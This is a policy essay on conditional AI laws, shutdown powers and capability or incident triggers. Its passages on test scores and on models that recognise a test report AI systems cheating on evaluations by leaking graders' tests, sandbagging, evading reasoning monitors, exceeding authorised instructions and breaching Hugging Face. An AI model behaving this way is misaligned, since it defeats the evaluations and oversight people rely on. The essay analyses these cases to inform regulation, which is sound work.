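# Conditional AI laws, emergency shutdown powers and international red lines

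## Why lawmakers would decide before the emergency

A conditional AI law sets out in advance what must or may happen if an AI system crosses a stated threshold. The threshold can be a capability, such as guiding an amateur through making a weapon, or an event, such as an accident that kills a certain number of people. Such laws are usually discussed alongside emergency shutdown powers, which let an official order a company to switch a model off, and international red lines, which are AI behaviours or uses that states agree never to allow. Interest in these measures grew in 2025 and 2026, as frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) improved their systems much faster than legislatures wrote rules for them.

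### The decision-speed gap

The decision-speed gap is the difference between how long an AI-driven harm takes to unfold and how long an institution takes to decide on a response.

Institutions act slowly. The EU's AI Act took about 39 months to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. The United States Congress has no comparable law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had three AI safety bills before it in September 2026 and that senators expected none of them to advance. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from that summer, was still in a House committee four months after its introduction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

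The usual measure of the speed of AI progress is the "time horizon" of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the length of task, in human time, that a given model completes half the time. On METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). More recent estimates show faster growth, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months on the plot that METR updated on 20 November 2026.

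If task length doubles every *d* months and a law takes *L* months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) while lawmakers work:

| Time taken | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (the AI Kill Switch Act in committee) | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 24 months (a hypothetical US law) | 11 times | 64 times |
| 39 months (the EU AI Act) | 48 times | 860 times |

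The right-hand column is arithmetic, not a forecast, and there are good reasons to distrust it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for a model barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. METR's November update added more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on them. METR's staff, for example, judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from company data that the real tasks models complete inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than METR's trend implies, and that the difference is widening.

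Other evidence points to acceleration. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and reported on 5 November 2026 that its models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research itself. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) emphasizes. The title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

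Naam's objection matters a great deal for forecasts of superintelligence, but less here, because a law that takes three years is slow compared with any of these trends, and because the length of a task is only an indirect guide to how fast harm arrives. The clearest recent case of fast harm is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Agents built on OpenAI's models broke in during an internal test. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. That is a partisan source, and the damage was limited. Still, the agents had finished before OpenAI understood what had happened, and legislatures rarely decide anything in two weeks.

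### Two early statements of the idea

Nobody knows how fast AI will improve, so lawmakers who want rules ready in time have reason to tie them to conditions instead of dates. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 23 colleagues, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, wrote that AI systems better than people in many critical fields might arrive within the current decade or the next, but that they could not say when. They wanted measures that would prepare governments for a sudden breakthrough and that people who disagree about timing could accept. "The key is policies that automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones," they wrote. Strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced quickly, and would relax if it did not.

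The part of that proposal that would relax requirements deserves more attention than it gets. A sceptic gives up little by accepting such a conditional rule, because they expect the strict requirements never to take effect.

Alongside the milestone idea, Bengio and colleagues pointed out that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because a slightly different setting or further training may bring the ability out. They therefore called for wide safety margins in decisions based on such tests, and said developers should have to prove that risks stay within limits. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict their autonomy, or halt their development and deployment. Until regulation was complete, they said, companies should publish "if-then" commitments stating the specific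 safety measures they would take if they found specific abilities in their models.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop that last idea in 2023, gave it its standard form in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will, if necessary, delay release or further development until they are.

His example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The imagined user has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The model has this capability if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. If so, the developer may offer the model only in ways that would make a determined user reliably fail to get such advice. It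 must also store the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, so that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone with the weights can remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even keep it.

Karnofsky defended this as a compromise. People who expect models that can act as weapons advisers next year would get safeguards next year if they are right, and people who expect such models never to arrive would have agreed to little beyond regular testing. A company also learns which safeguards it must have ready, and roughly when. He acknowledged that the science of testing was young, that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large profits, and that the approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He imagined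 that regulation based on proven commitments could come in as little as two years or so, around the autumn of 2026. By then California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a mid-2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that none of these laws obliges a developer to have safety practices that are adequate to the risk.

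### The four parts of a conditional commitment

Both proposals are conditional commitments, which are decisions made now about what must or may be done if a stated condition is later met. Any such commitment has four parts.

- The trigger is the condition that brings the commitment into effect. In Karnofsky's example it is a capability threshold, the ability to replace a weapons expert.
- The declaration is the finding that the trigger has been met. The declaring authority is the person or body whose finding counts in law.
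- The response is what must or may then happen. It might be tighter security, a delayed release, or a shutdown order, meaning a binding instruction to restrict, suspend or switch off a model.
- The lock is whatever protects the response from an override, which is a decision to waive, delay or rewrite the commitment when it is about to apply.

People who draft these commitments put most of their effort into the trigger and the response, and Karnofsky's example is detailed on both. It is less detailed on the declaration. Under the voluntary company policies he was describing, the company tests its own model and interprets the results, and outside audits are only intended. The lock is the least detailed part. He even suggested that early commitments include an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a rival outside the scheme came close to building a more capable model. This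 override, agreed beforehand, is sensible because a promise that binds only careful companies may let careless ones take the lead.

The policies that Bengio and colleagues propose should take effect "automatically" would also depend on an official decision. A test score has no legal effect until somebody with authority declares what it means, and that person can come under pressure to delay the declaration.

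A lock depends heavily on what happens by default if nobody decides anything after the trigger is met. Delay favours caution if the safeguards apply unless someone lifts them, but it favours the developer if they apply only once someone imposes them.

### Rules, powers, duties and red lines

Public debate runs together four legal devices that work quite differently. Suppose a parliament is worried about the weapons-adviser model.

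It could bar companies from releasing a model with that ability unless determined users reliably fail to extract the advice. The rule would bind companies as soon as the declaring authority made its finding, without anyone having to issue an order.

It could instead authorise a minister to suspend any such model. The model would then stay on the market unless the minister used this power, and the minister might leave it unused for good reasons or bad ones.

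The parliament could instead require every developer to test for the ability, keep a working means of withdrawing a model, and file a plan. A company can fully meet this duty to prepare and still release the model.

Lastly, the parliament could forbid anyone to build such a model at all. This kind of ban, called a red line, applies from the first day without any triggering event, but the parliament must still say who will detect a breach and what happens then.

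Real proposals combine these. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order shutdowns and would require companies to keep the means of carrying them out, so "kill switch" can refer to either the power or the duty. "Red line" is also ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues used "red-line capabilities" for abilities that would trigger extra safety measures, which makes them capability thresholds. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal to governments, uses the phrase for outright prohibitions.

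### Who wants what

Supporters of triggers mostly argue from uncertainty. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, did so in 2024, after California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill. Opponents of the bill were demanding "evidence-based" policy, and Transformer argued that a trigger meets that demand exactly, because no restriction applies until the evidence appears, and until then companies only have to make a plan and test their models. It added that if lawmakers waited for the evidence before they started legislating, the process could take another 24 months, by which time it might be too late.

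Members of this camp disagree about enforcement. Some would leave commitments to the companies. Others, including Transformer, would legally require companies to write commitments and keep them, without dictating the content. They argue that nobody yet knows enough about which abilities to look for or how to test for them. A third group wants the government to write the thresholds itself. ARI is close to this view. It contends that over two years, each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments, and no outside standard stopped them.

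Another camp wants a ban or a pause now. Its main bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, and pause advanced AI development until that department had rules in place. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

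A ban needs a definition as much as a trigger does, and the sponsors changed theirs within the month. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any AI able to disempower humanity. The difference is large in practice. On the day of the first announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the first wording might have banned it.

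The pause in the bill is also conditional, but development is stopped by default. It resumes only once the government has built its agency and written its rules, so slow lawmaking would hold back the developers. Phil Aroneanu, speaking for Irreplaceable, a group campaigning for a halt to all frontier development, similarly told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good law (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Triggers are meant to close the decision-speed gap by speeding up the response, whereas Aroneanu would close it by slowing down AI.

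Paul Christiano, whom Transformer credited as one of the pioneers of if-then commitments, has also moved towards a pause. In November 2026 Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, called for a pause until alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the ends people intend) and security are in much better shape, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Mother Jones describes fears on that timescale as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. He and the defenders of triggers disagree about how much warning to expect. A trigger helps only if tests reveal the dangerous ability early enough for the response to matter, so it is of little use to someone who expects only months between warning and catastrophe, or no warning at all.

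Those who want neither start with economic objections. President Trump regards AI as vital to global competition and the stock market, and has encouraged "self-policing". The accord that he and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors. Opponents of restrictions also argue that China would continue if the United States stopped. Sanders replies that Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated over nuclear weapons despite their rivalry. Other sceptics, the ones Transformer was answering, object to acting on risks that have not yet materialised.

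Many members of Congress fit none of these descriptions. According to the Associated Press, the leading proposals in late 2026 were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting. Most of these would apply whether or not any threshold had been crossed. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, while Trump remains in office. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them 56 Senate seats and describes the shape of any AI law as still unclear.

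His administration still intervened in June 2026, when it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. It objects that officials acted at their own discretion when there should have been a fair and clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model.

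## Triggers based on what a model can do

A clear procedure for restricting a model must first state which models it covers. Lawmakers have defined coverage by the amount of computation used in training, the cost of training, test scores, and written descriptions of a dangerous ability. The criteria that are easiest to check reveal the least about danger. Anyone with the developer's records can count computation, but two models with the same count can differ greatly in what they can do. A description such as "able to guide an amateur through making a chemical weapon" specifies the danger exactly, but finding out whether a model fits it may take months of laboratory work.

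### Computation

A compute threshold takes effect once the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model passes a set figure. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

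The developer calculates the total number of operations by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the speed of each chip, and the share of that speed achieved in practice. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip in 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 35% of that speed, 10,000 of these chips would pass the EU's threshold in about 33 days and the American threshold in about 11 months. A developer therefore knows before it starts a training run whether the run will cross the threshold. Tests of ability can't show this in advance because they need an existing model.

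The AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The developer may then argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The threshold therefore mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission must make its case first.

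Computation fails as a measure of danger when developers learn to reach the same ability with less of it. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months. A model that needed 10^25 operations would need about an eighth of that two years later, and the law's presumption would no longer apply to it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so an official watching only operation counts would have missed it.

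A count of computing operations is still good enough to decide which developers must pay for serious testing, but it would be a poor reason to switch a model off. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It advises lawmakers to plan for replacing the metric as well as updating the number.

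### Cost and revenue

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have estimated the cost from average cloud-computing prices at the start of training. Supporters cited the $100 million threshold to reassure start-ups that the bill would not cover them. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the same cost threshold. It also covered models trained to imitate a frontier model, a process called distillation, at a cost of more than $5 million, since distillation can cheaply reproduce much of an expensive model's ability.

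A fixed spending threshold covers fewer models over time because computation gets cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two years, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost $50 million to train in two years, and the law would no longer cover it. Developers would also argue over which costs to include, such as failed runs, early experiments, or chips bought at a discount.

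SB 53 replaced the cost test with one based on company revenue. Only frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a safety framework, and New York's final text adopted the same figure. Revenue is easy to check because it appears in company accounts. However, it measures the company rather than the model, so a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing avoids the fuller duties however capable its model is.

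### Test scores

A law could instead refer directly to performance on a test. METR's time horizon is an obvious candidate because legislators can understand its unit, hours of skilled human work. A bill might require extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more. It would also have to specify the success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model's horizon at both 50% and 80% success, and the 80% horizon is shorter.

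The bill would need to specify much more than that, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR (2026) evaluated the model in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids as cheating. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

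METR then calculated the 50% horizon in three ways. The last column of this table applies the hypothetical 40-hour threshold to METR's best estimate.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | 40-hour threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
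| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

The model and the test runs are the same in every row, so the scoring rule alone determines whether the law applies. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

There is a reasonable case for counting cheating as failure, because a model that steals an answer has not shown that it can do a week's work. But breaking out of a test environment takes skill, and a lawmaker who worries about loss of control has more reason to fear a model that does this than one that fails without cheating. If cheating counts as success, however, the resulting estimate of 270 hours no longer measures the length of the tasks the model can complete. Ignoring the cheating attempts avoids this choice, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five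 years of full-time work.

I would use separate measures for a model's time horizon and its cheating. A drafter could count cheating as failure when calculating the horizon and make a high rate of cheating a separate ground for restriction. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so the law would still have to stop anyone from adjusting the wording to get the result they want.

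How a law treats uncertainty matters as much as how it treats cheating. A law that restricted every model unless testers could rule out a horizon of 40 hours would have restricted Sol even under METR's standard rule, because the interval reaches 40. A law that required testers to be confident that the horizon exceeded 40 hours would not have restricted Sol, either under that rule or with the cheating attempts left out.

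A 40-hour threshold was also beyond what METR could measure well. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, so any estimate of several days is an extrapolation. METR's November update added much longer tasks, which should improve these measurements.

METR relied instead on OpenAI's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, which persuaded its staff that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. They therefore concluded that it fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. That seems sensible, but part of the evidence came from OpenAI, whose communications and legal teams also had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers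 not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". As Mother Jones points out, company policy decides whether groups like METR get access, and the arrangement is far less independent than the law expects of bank examiners.

Some tests stop being useful because models reach the top of the scale, where scores cannot distinguish a model that has barely mastered the test from one that is far better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. If a law required mild safeguards at a score of 70% and strict ones at 90%, legislators could not use the same test to add a third level for still more capable models.

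The ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on the set-up. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra reached 99.9% with a software layer that rival developers cannot use, and 62.7% with a neutral one. Astra would therefore cross a legal threshold of 80% only with the first layer.

High scores can also cause false alarms. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. This supports Naam's complaint that tests with checkable answers overstate what models can do in practice. Open-ended tasks are a better guide, but people have to judge the results, and the developer will dispute their judgement if a restriction depends on it.

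### Described abilities

The remaining option is to describe the dangerous ability in words and leave the choice of tests to whoever applies the rule. Karnofsky's weapons adviser is one such description. The ideal test, which nobody could run, would give determined people without expertise some basic equipment and access to the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a similar group without the model.

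Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer describes the practical substitutes, starting with the most informative and expensive. Researchers can give volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps, using a harmless pathogen. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat, which shows where an amateur needs help and provides questions for later automated tests. Or they can ask the model chemistry and biology questions, which was the most common method when he wrote in 2024.

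The question tests are much easier than advising somebody who is building a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably not a competent adviser. The tests were therefore enough to clear models for as long as models did badly on them. Passing doesn't show whether a model is a competent adviser, so when a model does well, somebody must either pay for the laboratory study or assume that the model is dangerous. A law that relies on a description of what a model can do needs a default for this period, or the developer can keep selling the model while the experts argue.

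Experts disagree about particular models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety document, includes several outside assessments of the model's biological abilities. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's own high-level tests showed a slight decline from the previous Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio, another evaluator, found both gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. An official would have to choose among these findings or combine them.

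Automated AI research is even harder to define, because the danger comes from how fast a whole company progresses. The most precise attempt is Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. In Cotra's paraphrase (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026), a model meets the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

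METR estimated that benchmark scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, whereas Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, thinks Anthropic has already met it. The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period before October 2025, when AI may already have been helping, while Anthropic's definition uses an earlier period, when AI was not helping much.

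Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from settling the disagreement. Full disclosure might not settle it either, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

OpenAI uses a more concrete measure, the share of its own research tasks that agents complete without help. *Research acceleration* puts this at 46% in October 2026 for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models, so whether AI can "do AI research" depends on which tasks the definition includes. OpenAI believes the law should require laboratories to track and publish such indicators. This would give a declaring authority regular figures to work from,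 although the companies would still produce them.

### How sure to be before acting

All these measures leave some doubt, so lawmakers have to decide how much to accept. A trigger can raise a false alarm and restrict a harmless model, with a loss of C_fa, or it can miss a dangerous model and leave it unrestricted, with a loss of C_m.

Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the model is dangerous. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_fa, because it is a mistake only if the model is harmless. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C_m. Acting is therefore cheaper when *p* × C_m is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_fa, which rearranges to:

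*p* > C_fa/(C_fa + C_m)

The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cut-off if a miss costs $100 billion | Cut-off if a miss costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter security and monitoring | $100 million | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Three-month delay in release | $2 billion | 2% | 0.2% |
| One-year halt to training | $50 billion | 33% | 4.8% |

If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, tighter security and a delay are worth it whether a miss would cost $100 billion or $1 trillion. A halt is clearly not worth it at the lower estimate and only just worth it at the higher one. This is a good reason to attach different responses to different levels of evidence. A law whose only response was a shutdown would have to wait until officials were fairly sure the model was dangerous.

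The formula also shows where the opponents disagree. Someone who fears losing ground to China will treat a false alarm as much worse than the developer's lost sales, which raises every cut-off. Someone who thinks a miss could kill everyone will set C_m so high that almost any suspicion justifies almost any restriction, and then the formula isn't much help. It can be more useful to work backwards from a cut-off. A person who wants to wait for a 10% chance of danger is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and can be asked to defend that ratio.

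The formula assumes that the response prevents all the harm. If a three-month delay would prevent only $50 billion of the $100 billion in harm shown in the table, the cut-off rises from 2% to 3.8%.

### The margin between tests

Developers keep improving models between tests. If ability doubles every *d* months and tests take place every *t* months, a model that scores just below the trigger on one test could be 2^(*t*/*d*) times as capable by the next. A trigger meant to catch models before they reach a dangerous level therefore has to be set below that level by the same factor.

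With tests every six months and a doubling time of four months, the level grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. If 40 hours is the dangerous level, the trigger should be about 14 hours. A doubling time of seven months gives a factor of 1.8 and a trigger of 22 hours.

Safeguards also take time to put in place. If they need *r* months, the factor becomes 2^((*t* + *r*)/*d*). Two months of preparation would lower the trigger in the first example from 14 hours to 10. GPT-5.6 Sol, with a standard reading of 11.3 hours, would have met the lower trigger but not the higher one.

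More frequent testing allows a higher trigger, which means fewer false alarms. With monthly tests and no preparation time, the factor is only 1.2 and the trigger is about 34 hours. But if progress sped up to a doubling every two months, six-monthly tests would need a factor of 8 and a trigger of 5 hours. It would be better for a law to contain the formula and have an official update *d* than to fix the trigger in hours.

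I doubt that the formula alone should set the margin, because it assumes steady growth. Capability rises in jumps as new models arrive and, as Fithian found, some tenfold increases in task length are much easier than others. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises the more basic objection that a point on a test does not stand for a fixed amount of ability the way a degree Celsius stands for a fixed difference in temperature. A trigger can still work, since it only requires that models above the line are generally more dangerous than those below it. The objection is more serious for the margin, which depends on how far apart two models are. Hours of work can at least be doubled, although a model that can work for twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. On a test marked out of 100, a model that has already scored 60 cannot double its score, so testers would have to look at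 how much scores have risen between past tests.

Measurement error can also be larger than the margin. Under METR's standard rule, the top of the interval for Sol was 3.5 times the best estimate. Allowing for both this error and six months of growth would put the trigger at about 4 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Transformer describes as roughly level with Sol on the standard rule, would have been far above that trigger. Measuring better would reduce false alarms more than refining the formula in any way.

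### Models that recognise a test

Cheating can inflate a model's score, but a model may also do worse on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". They call a model "evaluation aware" if it recognises that it is being tested. METR observed Sol reasoning about its test environment. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

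It is much less clear whether models are already hiding dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra is, because its biology results hardly improved while it got better at other things. He thinks the best explanation is that the model sensed it was being tested and tried less hard, consciously or not. Another possibility is that OpenAI did not make it better at biology. Flat scores are weak evidence of sandbagging, but they are also weaker evidence of safety than they used to be.

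Suppose that, before testing, a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. The test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the model passes, its chance of being dangerous falls to about 0.6%. This is below the illustrative 2% cut-off for a three-month delay, so the developer may release the model.

Now suppose that dangerous models sometimes recognise the test, so it catches only 50% of them. After a clean result, the chance of danger is 2.8%, which is above the cut-off, so the release should wait. With these numbers, a clean result is enough to justify release only if the test catches at least about two-thirds of dangerous models. Nobody knows the true rate, because a dangerous model that successfully hides its abilities looks just like a harmless one.

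The same doubt applies to tests of behaviour. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds what its instructions authorise. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement may be real, but a model that knew it was being tested could also score zero, and Mowshowitz describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without showing it.

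METR had anticipated this problem in its post on Sol. Its staff found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. They wrote that they could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. They thought a traditional test before release could not check for this, because evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems.

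Karnofsky recommends giving skilled researchers enough time and resources to get the best performance they can out of a model by changing prompts, adding tools or training it further. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version of the model. Reading a model's reasoning is useful only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, so the new finding about GPT-6.2 Astra is worrying.

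Another approach is to observe models doing ordinary work. This suits automated AI research particularly well, because a company wants its models to do as much of that work as possible and would notice if they held back. It does not suit weapons advice, because no legitimate everyday use would reveal the ability. For weapons, a declaring authority should treat a test that finds no dangerous ability as one piece of evidence and insist on a wider safety margin.

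### The thresholds of 2020

Some critics think thresholds fail because people move them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short forum post, describes a commitment that someone might have written in 2020 to pause AI development if an AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their aims, escaped containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. The post argues that models have now done all of this, or nearly all, and that companies should therefore act as though they had made the commitment, pausing until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

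One reply is that nobody actually made this commitment, and that it is easy to write conditions in hindsight that models have already met. The conditions are also very broad, since "some degree of agentic capabilities" covers a program that books flights. If a pause has large downsides and such a program has a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, the cut-off formula does not support pausing. On this view, people have learned that the imagined thresholds were too low.

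I think this reply works for the condition about agents but not for the one about containment. In 2020 an escape in a toy example might have seemed alarming enough to justify a pause. The agents that breached Hugging Face got into a real company's systems. Anyone who would once have stopped for the toy example should explain why the real one is less serious. The absence of a catastrophe so far is a weak explanation, because a trigger with a safety margin is supposed to take effect before a catastrophe happens.

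The post is less convincing about what should happen next. It dismisses arguments over whether models have met the conditions, because it says developers should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous. But nearly every model is potentially dangerous to some degree, and a suspicion strong enough to justify better security may be too weak to justify stopping all development. The proposed pause also has no clear end, since it would last until safety researchers agreed, and they could disagree for years. Karnofsky's version avoids this by naming the safeguards in advance.

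Still, the post identifies a real weakness. One commenter saw retroactive commitments as a defence against getting used to danger gradually, and a threshold that officials can revise at any time offers no such defence. Bommasani and colleagues are right that thresholds must change as technology does, but the freedom to change them also makes it easy to raise one just as a model approaches it. A law could allow changes only when no model is close to the threshold, and require whoever proposes a change to state whether the probability of danger, the harm from missing it or the harm from a false alarm has changed, and to give the evidence.

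## Triggers based on harm and accidents

An incident threshold is a trigger that depends on an event, such as a number of deaths, an amount of damage or a loss of control. Experts can argue for months about what a test result means, but an accident gives them less to argue about. The disadvantage is that something has to go wrong first. How badly depends on the wording, and the American bills and laws of 2025 and 2026 differ tenfold on the dollar amount of damage alone.

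### How the laws define an incident

The widest definition is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. It calls any of the following a "covered incident":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
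- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of lost control include a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions without permission, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Only the second item on the list requires anyone to suffer harm. The first doesn't require the AI to be at fault, so an employee obstructing a shutdown would apparently be enough to meet it.

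California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. News reports usually shorten this definition to 50 deaths or $1 billion.

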